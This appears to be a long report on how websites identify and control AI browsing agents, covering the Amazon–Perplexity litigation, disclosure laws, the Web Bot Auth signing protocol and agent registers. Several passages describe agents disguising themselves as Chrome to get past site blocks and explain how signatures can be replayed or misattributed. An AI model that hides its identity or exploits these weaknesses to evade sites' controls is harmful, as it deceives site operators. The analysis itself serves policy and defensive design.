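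Amazon also demands both that the agent identify itself and that it leave when asked. Perplexity objects to identifying the agent chiefly because Amazon would then make it leave. A rule could require agents to identify themselves but let sites refuse them only for limited reasons, such as security problems or repeated failed orders. Perplexity would then have much less reason to hide its agent, and Amazon would still know whose agent it was dealing with. But Amazon would lose its freedom to turn away a competitor, which may be what it cares about most.

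### Civil liberties groups, publishers and doubts about the ruling

EFF welcomed the decision, writing that big companies too often use the CFAA against newcomers with useful tools. Its brief had warned that if websites could forbid software they disliked, they could ban password managers and screen readers. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, were more concerned about journalists and researchers. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argues that automated tools are often the only way to investigate large platforms, and that Comet resembles many of these tools. Jake Karr, an attorney at the Knight Institute, called the ruling "a win for user control" in the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

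The EFF's brief cites a ProPublica investigation in which journalists wrote a program that simulated an Amazon shopper without a Prime subscription. They found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. If the program had identified itself as ProPublica's, Amazon could have shown it a different ranking. Strictly requiring agents to identify themselves would make such audits unreliable, since some sites already serve different pages to agents that do. That's a good reason to exempt research, but a weak one to exempt assistants that place orders, because they don't need to hide what they are to buy something.

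Publishers were mostly worried about their own sites. Digital Content Next, another trade group, told the court that keeping the injunction "will advance, not harm, journalism", according to MediaPost's *News Industry At Odds With Free Speech Advocates Over Amazon's Perplexity Ban*. An agent in a subscriber's browser can read paywalled articles just as Comet reads a customer's account, so a newspaper that wants to keep AI companies out has reason to dislike the ruling.

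Legal commentators disagree about how stable the Ninth Circuit's ruling is. McCarthy (2026), who had called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort", welcomed the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman raised several doubts. He cited Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, which, as he understood the murky facts, supplied software that ticket brokers ran themselves. If responsibility lies with the person running the software, Ticketmaster should perhaps have sued the brokers. Goldman thinks courts will now look closely at how much a provider does for its users, and that the provider becomes responsible past some "undefined and currently invisible line". Companies may have to pay for a lawsuit to find out where that line is.

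Goldman also asked what happens to users if Perplexity isn't liable. The panel invoked lenity partly to protect users, but its answer treats the user as the one who accesses Amazon. A hacking claim against customers would probably be difficult, since they have permission to enter their own accounts, but it would be easier to claim that they broke Amazon's terms.

### Laws that require an AI to identify itself

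Several laws require disclosure of AI, but they mainly protect people who might mistake a machine for a human. California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to communicate with someone online with the intent to mislead them into thinking it is human, if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A typical target is a fake social media account that praises a product.

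A retailer might still try to use this law against a shopping agent, because the law's definition of a person includes companies, but it would fit poorly. The law defines a bot as an automated account in which almost none of the activity is the result of a person, whereas Comet works inside a real customer's account. An assistant that places a genuine order also isn't deceiving the shop about what it is ordering.

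Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is more general. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty is owed to "natural persons", meaning human beings, so a shop has no right under Article 50 to know that Comet's assistant is an AI when it loads a product page from the shop's web server. If the assistant opened a chat with a human employee to ask about a late parcel, the employee would have a much better claim to be told. Even then, Article 50 wouldn't oblige the assistant to change its user-agent string.

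Neither US federal law nor EU law generally requires software to name itself to a website. The US BOTS Act of 2016 forbids getting around the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits, but it doesn't require software to give its name, and it wouldn't apply to other purchases, such as batteries. The web's technical standards discourage false names, but they aren't laws. Ropes & Gray reports growing interest in federal and state legislation on AI agents, so the law may change.

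### Contract terms and the block on Muse

A website can try to use a contract to create the missing duty for agents to identify themselves. In March 2026 Amazon changed its agreement with the merchants who sell through its site, requiring their AI agents to identify themselves as automated and to stop if Amazon asks. This covers software that manages a merchant's listings, but not a shopper's assistant. eBay's user agreement of February 2026 goes further and bans "buy-for-me agents" that don't have eBay's permission, even if they identify themselves.

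In September 2026, Amazon used its terms for shoppers against Meta's new AI assistant, Muse. Constantin reports that customers who sent Muse to the store began to see a popup stating that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the Conditions of Use, which the customers had agreed to. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, but Meta declined. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to capture and store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of the store. Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

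Amazon recognised Muse even though, according to Amazon, Muse gave no name. A site with Amazon's resources can evidently detect some undeclared agents, so a name is less essential to blocking them than Amazon implies in its argument against Perplexity. A small shop can't count on detecting them.

A website can win on a contract claim even if its hacking claim fails. The recruitment analytics company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the CFAA. But the lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray. The law firm Pearl Cohen expects contracts to become the main issue in disputes over agents that run on users' own devices.

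hiQ was a party to the agreement it broke, however. In a dispute over a shopping agent, the customer has clearly agreed to the shop's terms, but the agent's operator may not have. The shop can then argue that the operator agreed to the terms in some other way, or that it wrongfully induced customers to break them. It can also act against the customers, by closing their accounts or even suing them, but few shops would want to do that to people who are trying to buy something.

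Goldman warns more broadly that relying on terms of service could expose people to serious legal liability for ordinary browsing. If every website sets its own conditions for software, people would have to check each site's terms before visiting to avoid that risk. An assistant that compares prices at twenty shops would have to comply with twenty sets of terms, some of which might require it to give its name while others might ban it. A shop that requires a name would still need a way to verify it when the request comes from a customer's home connection.

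## Web Bot Auth: signing each request

When an agent runs on a customer's own computer, a site can't identify its operator from the network address. If the agent signs its requests, the site can check its name wherever they come from. OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare already sign some of their traffic using a method called Web Bot Auth, and an IETF working group is trying to make it a standard. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google wrote the group's current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (September 2026).

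### How signing works

A public-key signature uses two matching keys, which are long numbers that a program generates together. The agent's operator publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret. Software that has the private key can compute a signature for a piece of text, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. If even one character of the text changes, the check fails. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so an agent can prove its identity to many sites without giving them a secret. A password wouldn't work as well, because any site that received it could use it to pose as the agent elsewhere.

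Web Bot Auth applies this to web requests in four steps:

1. The operator publishes its public keys in a file at a fixed place on its domain. OpenAI's file is at `chatgpt.com/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.
2. Before sending a request, the agent signs chosen parts of it with the private key. It adds three headers, which contain the signature, a list of the parts it covers, and the address of the key file.
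3. The site fetches the key file from that address and finds the right key. It keeps a copy, so it doesn't have to fetch the file for every request.
4. The site puts together the same text from the request it received and checks the signature against it.

An intermediary can do the last two steps for the site. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* adds that a site can avoid delay by sending the page first and checking the signature afterwards. If the check fails, the site can penalise that caller's later requests.

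The third step creates a risk, because a stranger chooses which address the site fetches. A hostile client could point the site to a huge file, or to a machine inside the site's network that outsiders can't reach. Meunier and Major advise sites to limit the file's size and the time they wait for it, and not to fetch from private addresses.

### One signed request, line by line

In August 2025 the software developer Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, asked ChatGPT's browsing agent to visit a page on his site and logged the headers that arrived. These are the relevant ones, reordered and with long values shortened:

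```
GET /test-url-context
Host: simonwillison.net
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh; ...) ... Chrome/138.0.0.0 ...
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path" "signature-agent");
                 created=1754340838;
                 keyid="otMqcjr1...";
                 expires=1754344438;
                 nonce="_8jbGwfL...";
                 tag="web-bot-auth";
                 alg="ed25519"
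Signature: sig1=:1AxfqHoc...:
Signature-Agent: "https://chatgpt.com"
```

| Part | What it means here |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Input` | What the signature covers, and how to check it |
| `sig1` | A label that connects the signature to its description |
| `"@authority"` | The signature covers the host, simonwillison.net |
| `"@method"` | It covers the type of request, GET, which asks for a page |
| `"@path"` | It covers the page, /test-url-context |
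| `"signature-agent"` | It covers the address of the keys, so nobody can substitute another |
| `created` | The agent signed at 20:53:58 UTC on 4 August 2025 |
| `expires` | The signature is valid for one hour |
| `keyid` | A short code computed from the public key, which tells the site which key to use |
| `nonce` | A random value that helps a site notice a repeated request |
| `tag` | The signature is for Web Bot Auth and no other purpose |
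| `alg` | The signature method, Ed25519 |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |
| `Signature-Agent` | The operator's keys are at chatgpt.com |

The draft requires `created`, `expires`, `keyid` and `tag`, but not the nonce. ChatGPT's agent signed a text like this:

```
"@authority": simonwillison.net
"@method": GET
"@path": /test-url-context
"signature-agent": "https://chatgpt.com"
"@signature-params": (everything after "sig1=" in Signature-Input)
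```

Willison's site could write out the same five lines from the request and use OpenAI's public key to check the signature against them. If someone had changed the page or the expiry time on the way, the lines would have differed and the check would have failed. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* examines a request from three days earlier with the same `keyid`, and confirms that the `keyid` matches a key OpenAI had published.

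The signed text doesn't include the user-agent string, which described the agent as Chrome on a Mac, though another header gave the system as Linux. Willison thought at first that ChatGPT was being dishonest, until he noticed the `Signature-Agent` line. The agent uses a version of Chrome's software, so the Chrome string gets it pages it can display, while the signature identifies OpenAI. Browser makers had to use the user-agent string both to get suitable pages and to identify themselves, and they ended up sending false names.

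This agent signs its requests but sends a Chrome user-agent string, so it identifies itself only to sites that check signatures. A site that reads only the string will still take it for a person. OpenAI could have added a name at the end of the string, as Cloudflare did with `MyBotCrawler/1.1` in an example published with its 2025 proposal for signing. But the agent would then probably have lost some access, judging by Chen and colleagues' test with a full browser.

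### What a valid signature proves

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at the URL it points to signed the covered message. In Willison's case, someone with a private key matching one published at chatgpt.com had signed the request for that page of his site. OpenAI controls chatgpt.com and has good reason to guard its keys, so the signature almost certainly came from OpenAI. But this conclusion depends on knowing who controls chatgpt.com, which the signature doesn't show. A valid signature that points to an unfamiliar domain only lets the site recognise the same signer next time.

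Even a familiar domain may not reveal who is directing the visit. Cloudflare's Browser Rendering service runs browsers in the cloud for customers and signs their requests, which identifies the service but not the customer. According to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, the company's URL Scanner runs on the same service but has a separate signature so that sites can tell it apart. Separate signatures for BrowserBase's customers could have settled much of the argument over how many disguised requests were Perplexity's, although a company trying to hide its visits, as Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing, wouldn't sign them.

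A signature also doesn't show that the agent is harmless, since a scraper can publish a key as easily as a search engine can. It doesn't show that a person authorised what the agent did, either. The draft leaves out authorisation and delegation, even when a request has two signatures. In one of its examples, Alice's agent uses a remote browser to fetch a page. The agent signs the request, then the browser adds its own signature, which also covers the agent's. The site can tell that the browser forwarded a request signed by the agent, but not whether the agent authorised the browser to act for it, let alone whether Alice did.

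A Web Bot Auth signature doesn't cover the body of a request by default, and orders are usually in the body. If Comet's assistant signed its requests and ordered ten blenders instead of one, Amazon might still have no proof that the agent had ordered ten. To cover the body, an agent must first add a header with a digest, a short code computed from the body's contents, and then sign that header.

Finally, the signature doesn't show which AI model is running, or whether one is running. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a scripted program can use an authenticated agent's identity, and argues for a further check that a model is involved. Most websites probably don't need this check. A newspaper that bars OpenAI, for example, wants to stop the company from taking its articles whether or not a language model chose them.

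The proof also depends on the site checking it properly. Suppose an impostor publishes a key at evil.example and sends a site signed requests. The site saves the key under its `keyid`. The impostor then signs another request with the same key, but gives chatgpt.com as the key address. A site that looks up keys by `keyid` alone finds the saved key, verifies the signature, and attributes the request to OpenAI. OpenAI can't detect or stop this, because the site never looks at OpenAI's key file. The draft therefore requires sites to save each key together with the address it came from, and to accept it only for that address.

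### Copying a signature

Anyone who sees a signed request can copy its headers and send them again, which is called a replay. Encryption hides the headers on their way to the site, but the site's staff, its hosting company and its intermediary can see them. Signatures can also be exposed when logs leak or when someone publishes them, as Willison did when he printed a complete signature on his blog.

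His readers could only have used the signature to fetch the same page for the rest of the hour, because it covered the host, the method and the path. But an agent can comply with the draft by signing only the host and the address of its keys. Anyone who copies that kind of signature can use it to send any request to the same site until it expires.

Suppose a newspaper lets ChatGPT's agent past its bot filter, the agent's signatures cover only the newspaper's host, and a scraper finds one of those signatures in a leaked log. The scraper can download the newspaper's archive while posing as ChatGPT until the signature expires. At ten requests a second, it could fetch 864,000 pages in 24 hours, the longest validity period the draft recommends. The one-hour period in Willison's log would allow 36,000. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, the company's guide for bot operators, says a one-minute period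 is often enough, and that would allow 600. The copied signature wouldn't work on any other site, but the newspaper would probably blame OpenAI for the traffic.

A site can stop replays by refusing any nonce it has already seen. It has to store each nonce until the signature expires and share the list across all its servers, or a copied request sent to a different server would be accepted. The draft leaves nonce checking to each site. Cloudflare recommends that agents include a nonce, but as of August 2026 it did not check for repeats.

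Meunier and Major recommend that the signature cover more than the host, but there are practical reasons not to require it. Intermediaries sometimes reorder the query parameters at the end of a web address, which would invalidate a signature over the whole address. To sign a digest of the body, an agent must have the entire body ready before it starts sending. An agent can also save data by reusing one signature for many requests on a connection, because compression lets it send a repeated header just once. Meunier and Major reject this last reason because someone could copy the reused signature.

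### Stolen keys and abandoned addresses

Anyone who steals the private key can sign requests from any network. Address checks don't have this weakness, because an impostor would need to send its requests through the operator's own machines.

The draft has no revocation, a way to tell sites at once that a key is no longer valid. If a key is stolen, the operator can only remove it from the key file and wait for sites to fetch the file again. The draft's sample file lets sites keep their copies for 24 hours, so a site that fetched the file just before the operator removed the key could go on accepting the thief's signatures for almost a day. Meunier and Major note that short signature lifetimes take effect faster, but these only limit the use of existing signatures, and a thief with the key can keep making new ones.

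Operators could tell sites to fetch the key file every few minutes, but this would increase traffic and delays. Under the draft, a site that can't reach the file must not discard its saved keys, because otherwise an outage at one operator could make all its agents unverifiable everywhere.

Instead of stealing keys, a dishonest operator can more easily misbehave until sites block its address, then publish a new key at another address and return under a new identity. The draft accepts this limitation, stating that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". Signatures make OpenAI easier to hold to account because OpenAI would lose a great deal by giving up chatgpt.com. They do much less about an operator with no reputation to lose, unless new identities are hard to establish, for example because a register is slow to admit newcomers.

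### Requests without a signature

Most web requests, including nearly all of those from people, have no signature. Meunier and Major write that a site therefore learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature, "not that it is automated, not that it is human", and not that it is trying to evade anything. They add that the draft gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently.

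Filtering companies, however, may treat a bot without a valid signature as one that refused to identify itself. Edge Network's *Verified Agents*, which describes a service for checking signatures, has sample code that first looks for a valid one. If there isn't one, the code admits visitors who score at least 40 on a scale of how human they appear and blocks the rest, with the comment "automation that refused to identify itself".

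In that example, the low score already suggests automation, so the missing signature isn't the only evidence. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes the same approach, in which sites look for bot-like behaviour, such as very fast requests or an attempt to fetch every page, and restrict those visitors unless they prove an acceptable identity. This is a reasonable way to use signatures, but a visitor that doesn't sign hasn't necessarily "refused" to. It could be an archive's crawler whose developers haven't heard of Web Bot Auth, a Google agent that doesn't sign all its requests, or a person with a screen reader whom the filter has mistaken for a bot.

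A missing signature is stronger evidence against a bot when most well-behaved bots sign. Suppose 100 bots visit a site, 80 of them are well behaved, and none of the other 20 sign. If 8 of the well-behaved bots sign, then 72 of the 92 unsigned bots, or 78%, are well behaved, and the site has learned almost nothing, as Meunier and Major say. If 76 of them sign, only 4 of the 24 unsigned bots, or about 17%, are well behaved, and the site has good reason to suspect an unsigned bot. It will therefore be harder for an honest bot to go unsigned as Web Bot Auth becomes more widely used.

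A site may also be unable to check a request's signature, perhaps because the key file is temporarily unavailable. The draft advises sites to treat such a request as "unverified" rather than "invalid", which means the signature was checked and failed. An unverified request should go through the site's usual bot filter, as if it had no signature.

### What an operator gains by signing

Signing removes most of the benefit of impersonating an agent, because a scraper can copy the agent's name but can't sign requests as chatgpt.com. This helps only on sites that require the signature. As long as Google signs only some of its agent's requests, a site can't assume that an unsigned request naming that agent is fake.

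Signing also makes it cheaper for operators that don't own their network addresses to identify themselves honestly. Dedicated addresses are expensive, as Meunier and Major point out, but an operator that signs needs only a key and an HTTPS address for publishing the key. It can then change cloud companies and keep its reputation. Signing lets a newcomer earn trust over time, but its first signed request still comes from a domain that no site knows.

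An agent gains nothing by signing its requests to a site that has chosen to refuse it. From 15 September 2026, Cloudflare blocks AI agents and training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements, for domains that are new to its service. An agent that proves its name will still be blocked on those pages unless the site's owner changes the setting, but it might get in by posing as Chrome. In the earlier inequality, V > p × L, signing reduces V only by removing refusals that come from doubt about the agent's name. An agent refused because of a site's policy still has a motive to disguise itself.

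An operator could sign its requests to sites that welcome its agent and send unsigned requests to sites that don't. Unsigned requests with a Chrome user-agent string would look like any disguised agent's. The draft doesn't prevent this, because it lets the client decide whether to sign. OpenAI does not appear to sign selectively, since the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a project at MIT, reports that the agent signs every request.

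Signing is harder for agents that run in the user's own browser. Cloudflare demonstrated in 2025 that a Chrome extension can sign requests, but someone has to hold the private key. If every copy of the browser contained the same key, any user could extract it and sign as the company. If every copy had its own key, sites could use it to track the person across the web, and the draft warns against keys tied to an individual. The company could keep the key on its servers and sign each request there, but it would then learn which sites the user's agent visited, and every request would have to wait for the signature. A signature that covered only the host and lasted a day would reduce both problems, but it would also be the easiest kind to misuse.

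### The working group and its missed deadlines

Cloudflare's 2025 proposal included an alternative, mutual TLS, in which the client shows a certificate while the two sides are setting up encryption. A site can't ask every visitor for a certificate, because people without one would get an error message they couldn't skip, so Cloudflare suggested that bots first signal that they have one. Cloudflare preferred signed headers because the IETF had already published a general standard for them, and because sites can more easily change how they handle headers than how they handle encryption.

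The Web Bot Auth working group is building a way for willing bots to identify themselves. Its charter, which the IETF approved on 23 October 2025, covers search and training crawlers, web archives, link checkers, and agents that act for users. It excludes rating bots' reputations, defining a standard vocabulary for their intentions, and detecting bots that don't take part.

The charter set three deadlines for sending documents to the IESG, the committee that approves IETF standards. Specifications for authenticating bots and for conveying more information about them were due in April 2026. A guide to running the system, which must cover the system's effects on the openness of the web, was due in August. In early September the IETF still listed all three deadlines with no documents attached. The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September, according to the IETF's history page for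 *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group updates or replaces it.

The delay came partly from disagreement about whether the group should do this work at all. It met in Montréal less than two weeks after its charter was approved. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), the chairs dropped the planned presentations of proposals because so many participants wanted to discuss the problem first. Eric Rescorla argued that the internet is for users and that the aim should be to protect sites from heavy traffic without ending anonymous browsing. Alissa Cooper doubted that sites care about a bot's identity, which she thought was a poor proxy for its behavior. Brian Campbell suggested that mutual TLS would take fewer resources. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, conceded that they had perhaps "jumped the gun".

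Daniel Gillmor raised the most concrete objection. He imagined a bot from the magazine Consumer Reports that checks what prices a shop shows to an anonymous person. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could block it or show it different prices. ProPublica's investigation of Amazon depended on the same kind of anonymity. Under the current draft, the bot could leave its requests unsigned and still comply. But that helps only while sites accept unsigned bots, and they will have less reason to do so as more bots sign.

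Gillmor also feared that if the contest between sites and disguised bots continued anyway, the main result would be a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". Earlier in the meeting, Meunier had said that fair access for bots was one of the aims, but conceded that his proposal had gone straight to a solution. Signing takes few enough resources for small operators to do it, but Mark Nottingham saw the danger in reputation, which builds up over time and so favours bots that are already well known.

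The first two documents were due in April, but the group was still discussing use cases and competing proposals at an online meeting on 13 April, according to slides from the IETF (2026). The IETF (2026) agenda for 22 July allotted 40 minutes each to the signature draft and Rescorla's proposal for proving good standing anonymously.

### Who signs and who verifies in late 2026

Companies have started using Web Bot Auth without waiting for the standard. Their own documentation describes these signers:

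| Company | Traffic that it signs | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser | Every request |
| Google | Google-Agent | Some requests, as an experiment |
| Cloudflare | Browser Rendering and URL Scanner | Each with its own signature |

The OpenAI and Google agents run on company machines, where the private key is easier to protect. Signing is less established among crawlers. OpenAI tells sites to recognise its search crawler by its user-agent string and published IP addresses. Google only added instructions for checking signatures on 4 May 2026, according to its *Changelog*. It recommends that sites continue to check IP addresses and names.

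OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* lists four companies that check the browser's signatures automatically: Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN Security and the web host Vercel. Vercel's customers don't need to change anything to let the browser in, while customers of the other three can set a rule to allow it. OpenAI particularly asks sites that use HUMAN to let the verified browser through when it signs in and checks out, where an impostor could do the most damage. Because these companies check the signatures, a small site can use them without writing any software.

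The companies don't all use the same version of the protocol. The September draft requires a label in the `Signature-Agent` header, so that a site receiving several signatures in one request can match each to its key address. Google's agent already sends `g="https://agent.bot.goog"`, where `g` is the label. OpenAI's documentation still gives the older form, which has no label. Cloudflare's guide, updated in late August, follows earlier drafts and says verification will fail if the label is present. If the guide is accurate, Cloudflare can't verify the signatures that Google describes and has to recognise Google-Agent by its address. The new draft allows sites to accept both forms, so Cloudflare could fix this by updating its software.

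Cloudflare also departs from the draft's aim that a bot and a site should need no earlier relationship. Under the draft, a site can fetch an unfamiliar signer's keys and check its first request immediately. Cloudflare requires the operator to submit its key file through a form, and doesn't treat the bot's signatures as verified, even if they are correct, until it accepts the submission.

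## Registers of approved agents: Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard

A signature shows a site who sent a request, but the site still has to decide whether to let that sender in. A newspaper can easily decide this for OpenAI or Google, but not for thousands of small operators it has never heard of. It can instead rely on a register, a list of agents that some organisation has checked. Cloudflare keeps a register of all kinds of bots, while Visa and Mastercard keep registers of shopping agents.

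### How an agent gets onto Cloudflare's list

Cloudflare introduced a category called signed agents in August 2025. Its older list of verified bots was mainly for programs that work for one company, such as GPTBot, whereas a signed agent takes instructions from many users. The platform running the agent had to sign the agent's requests and follow Cloudflare's policy. The first four signed agents were ChatGPT agent, the cloud-browser services BrowserBase and Anchor Browser, and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block.

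Cloudflare has since brought agents into its main list, so they now apply to become Verified bots. Cloudflare's documentation page *Verified bots*, as of November 2026, gives two conditions. A bot must identify itself honestly, using a signature, reverse DNS, or a published address list with a stable user-agent string. It must also behave well, which includes obeying robots.txt, keeping to a reasonable request rate and not evading site owners' preferences. Signing requests is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a bot to be verified.

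Cloudflare staff used to review every application by hand, and operators had to email support to ask what had happened. Cloudflare rebuilt the process in August 2026, as Laxman explains in *BotBase for Operators*. The operator now fills in a form about what the bot does, how it uses the pages it reads, and whether the operator directs the bot or runs a platform for other people's agents. Software checks that the bot isn't already on the list, that its user-agent pattern doesn't overlap with another bot's, and that its signature, address list or DNS record works. A bot that passes can go onto the list immediately, and staff review doubtful cases. Operators can see why Cloudflare rejected a bot, correct the problem and apply again. Cloudflare now gets about seven times as many applications a year as it did in 2023.

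These checks show that the applicant controls the bot's keys or addresses. Cloudflare can judge the bot's conduct only from its traffic. It removes a bot if, for example, the traffic doesn't match the operator's stated purpose, or if an AI crawler ignores a crawl-delay line in robots.txt, even though crawl-delay isn't part of the IETF's standard for the file. An organisation that repeatedly breaks the rules with one bot can lose the status for all its bots.

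Cloudflare has a good deal of discretion in applying its rule about robots.txt. OpenAI and Google exempt some of their fetchers from the file, so some of the best-known fetchers would have trouble qualifying if Cloudflare applied the rule strictly.

### What the listing changes for a site

Cloudflare's basic bot protection used to let in every Verified bot by default. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that the label would only make a bot eligible to enter. Whether a site admits the bot now depends on the bot's category. Customers on every plan can set their own policy for three of Cloudflare's 11 categories: Search, Agent and Training. For each, they can block the bots everywhere, block them only on pages with advertisements, or let them in.

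The table shows Cloudflare's stated defaults for domains that have joined since 15 September 2026.

| Kind of bot | Pages with advertisements | Other pages |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, Search | Allowed | Allowed |
| Verified, Agent | Blocked | Allowed |
| Verified, Training | Blocked | Allowed |
| Not verified | Blocked | Blocked |

Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement suggests the owner wanted a person to see the page. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* reports that existing free accounts also moved to the new settings unless their owners opted out. An agent can't avoid a block by staying off the list, because each setting also stops some unverified bots of the same kind, according to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*.

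Customers can now make exceptions for the most popular personal agents by setting separate rules for them, according to Cloudflare's changelog, so a shop could admit ChatGPT's agent and refuse its rivals. Cloudflare is also building a control that would let larger customers admit or refuse bots based on what they do with a site's content afterwards. For example, a site could admit search crawlers that index a page and link back to it, but refuse any that reproduce the page. Bots that reproduce pages in full can't become Verified.

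### One purchase with a registered agent

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay have the narrower purpose of helping shops distinguish approved shopping agents from other bots. Cloudflare worked with both companies, and both schemes build on Web Bot Auth. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, describes how the schemes work on sites that use Cloudflare.

Suppose Maya asks a shopping assistant to buy a blender with her Visa card:

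1. The assistant's developer has already registered with Visa, and the assistant's public key is in a directory that Visa hosts.
2. The assistant requests the blender's page from the shop. It signs the request and includes the tag `agent-browser-auth`, which means it is only browsing. It also includes a nonce, a value it uses only once.
3. Cloudflare gets the key from Visa's directory. It checks the signature, the time limits and the tag, and confirms that nobody has recently used the same nonce. The shop then lets the assistant see the price and the delivery cost.
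4. The shop indicates how it wants the assistant to pay. The options are a network token, which stands in for the card number, an ordinary guest checkout, or a micropayment.
5. The assistant sends the payment request with a new signature, a new nonce and the tag `agent-payer-auth`. Cloudflare repeats its checks.
6. Visa links the transaction to Maya as the cardholder.

Mastercard's scheme uses the same kind of signature and its own directory, and American Express also plans to build on Web Bot Auth. The nonce check improves on Cloudflare's general Web Bot Auth service, which didn't check for repeated nonces as of August 2026.

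The assistant signs the requests in this purchase with its own key, but the shop learns of Maya's authorisation less directly. Lohe and Allen give a sample request from an agent browsing for a particular Visa cardholder. The signature covers only the host and the page, and no part of the request names the cardholder. The sample also has the general tag `web-bot-auth` instead of the browsing tag, so it may be simplified. A shop would need other information, from the assistant or from Visa, to connect such a request with Maya.

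The shop might also want to know what Maya asked for. Lohe and Allen include the shopper's instructions in their list of challenges, but none of the three solutions they describe would pass those instructions to the shop. If the assistant orders ten blenders instead of one, the shop can show that a registered assistant made the payment request, and Visa can say whose card it was, but they may still not know whether Maya wanted ten. The shop is still better off than Amazon was with Comet, because it knows that an agent placed the order and which developer to ask for records.

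Cloudflare also planned a ready-made rule that would let all agents registered with Visa or Mastercard bypass a shop's other bot protection. The rule would suit a shop that blocks most bots but doesn't want to lose sales. It would also give the card networks considerable influence over which agents can buy there.

### Finding someone to hold responsible

The idea of a public record for AI systems is older than these schemes. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) pointed out that investigators may not know who was responsible for an incident, and that people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. They proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, an identifier that others could use to look up information about it. They compared this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as the model. They thought identifiers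 were most justified for systems that could have a large effect on the world, for instance by making financial transactions.

The registers in use today mostly identify a service instead of a session. A site with a complaint about ChatGPT's agent can identify OpenAI, which can presumably find the session in its records. But some platforms, such as Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, run agents for many other businesses, and a site that can identify only the platform might block all of those businesses because of one business's agent. Amazon plans to give each business on AgentCore its own signing key, according to Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025). A site could then block only the business responsible, though the keys wouldn't identify the individual people using that business's agent.

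A register makes it easier to suspend an operator and to warn one, since Cloudflare, for example, requires a contact method for every Verified bot. It helps less with a lawsuit, because a plaintiff needs a person or company to sue, and the automatic checks that Laxman describes confirm only that someone controls a key or an address. Requiring company documents would make a register more useful to people with legal claims, but harder to join.

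Suspension could be a serious penalty. Lee and Becker write that more than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, and call losing trusted status across those domains "a deterrent with teeth". In the earlier inequality, V > p × L, a register increases L, the operator's loss if someone detects its disguise. There is little evidence so far that the threat of suspension changes what operators do. Perplexity's delisting is one possible test, but the later study by Seiden and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company had stopped disguising its fetches.

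A register of operators doesn't show whom an agent is acting for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show this by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the systems behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". The design uses three digital tokens: one identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and one records that the user has authorised the agent to act within certain limits.

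Maya's third token might let the assistant spend up to $80 at one shop before Friday. If the assistant ordered ten blenders for $600, the shop could refuse because the order exceeds her limit, and nobody would have to work out later what she had said. A request for a quiet blender is harder to check, because the shop can't tell from a spending limit whether the assistant chose a quiet one. The tokens could also reduce Maya's privacy, because the shop might learn who she is when it only needs to know that a real customer set the limit.

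Cloudflare has also begun to work on delegation. Its *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) proposes a collaborative approach to identifying and managing agents that act for people. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare announced a coalition on Trusted Agent Delegation to take the work to standards bodies, but did not name its members. The basic principle is that users and sites should keep their business relationship and security responsibilities when an agent comes between them.

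Cloudflare already has some partial measures. One is an experiment in which a platform adds a line such as `Forwarded: for="openai"` to a request to tell the site which company is using the platform. The site has to trust the platform to name the right company. Another is for shops with customer accounts. When an assistant that Cloudflare recognises logs in, the shop can see which account it is acting for, and can use a code called a hashed user ID to block that account without blocking the assistant's other users. Assistants that Cloudflare doesn't recognise look like ordinary traffic.

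### The entrenchment argument

Some critics object to the same power that would make suspension a useful penalty. Jordi Montes, a programmer who developed a payment service for AI agents, accused Cloudflare of building "an allowlist for the open web" and telling developers to apply for permission. Ingram, in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, quotes him at length and notes his commercial interest. Montes and others are worried about something like this:

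1. A few intermediaries filter traffic for much of the web.
2. Getting onto an intermediary's register takes effort and needs its approval.
3. Sites that use the intermediary refuse agents that aren't on the register.
4. Newcomers, open-source projects and people who run their own agents are the least likely to be on it.

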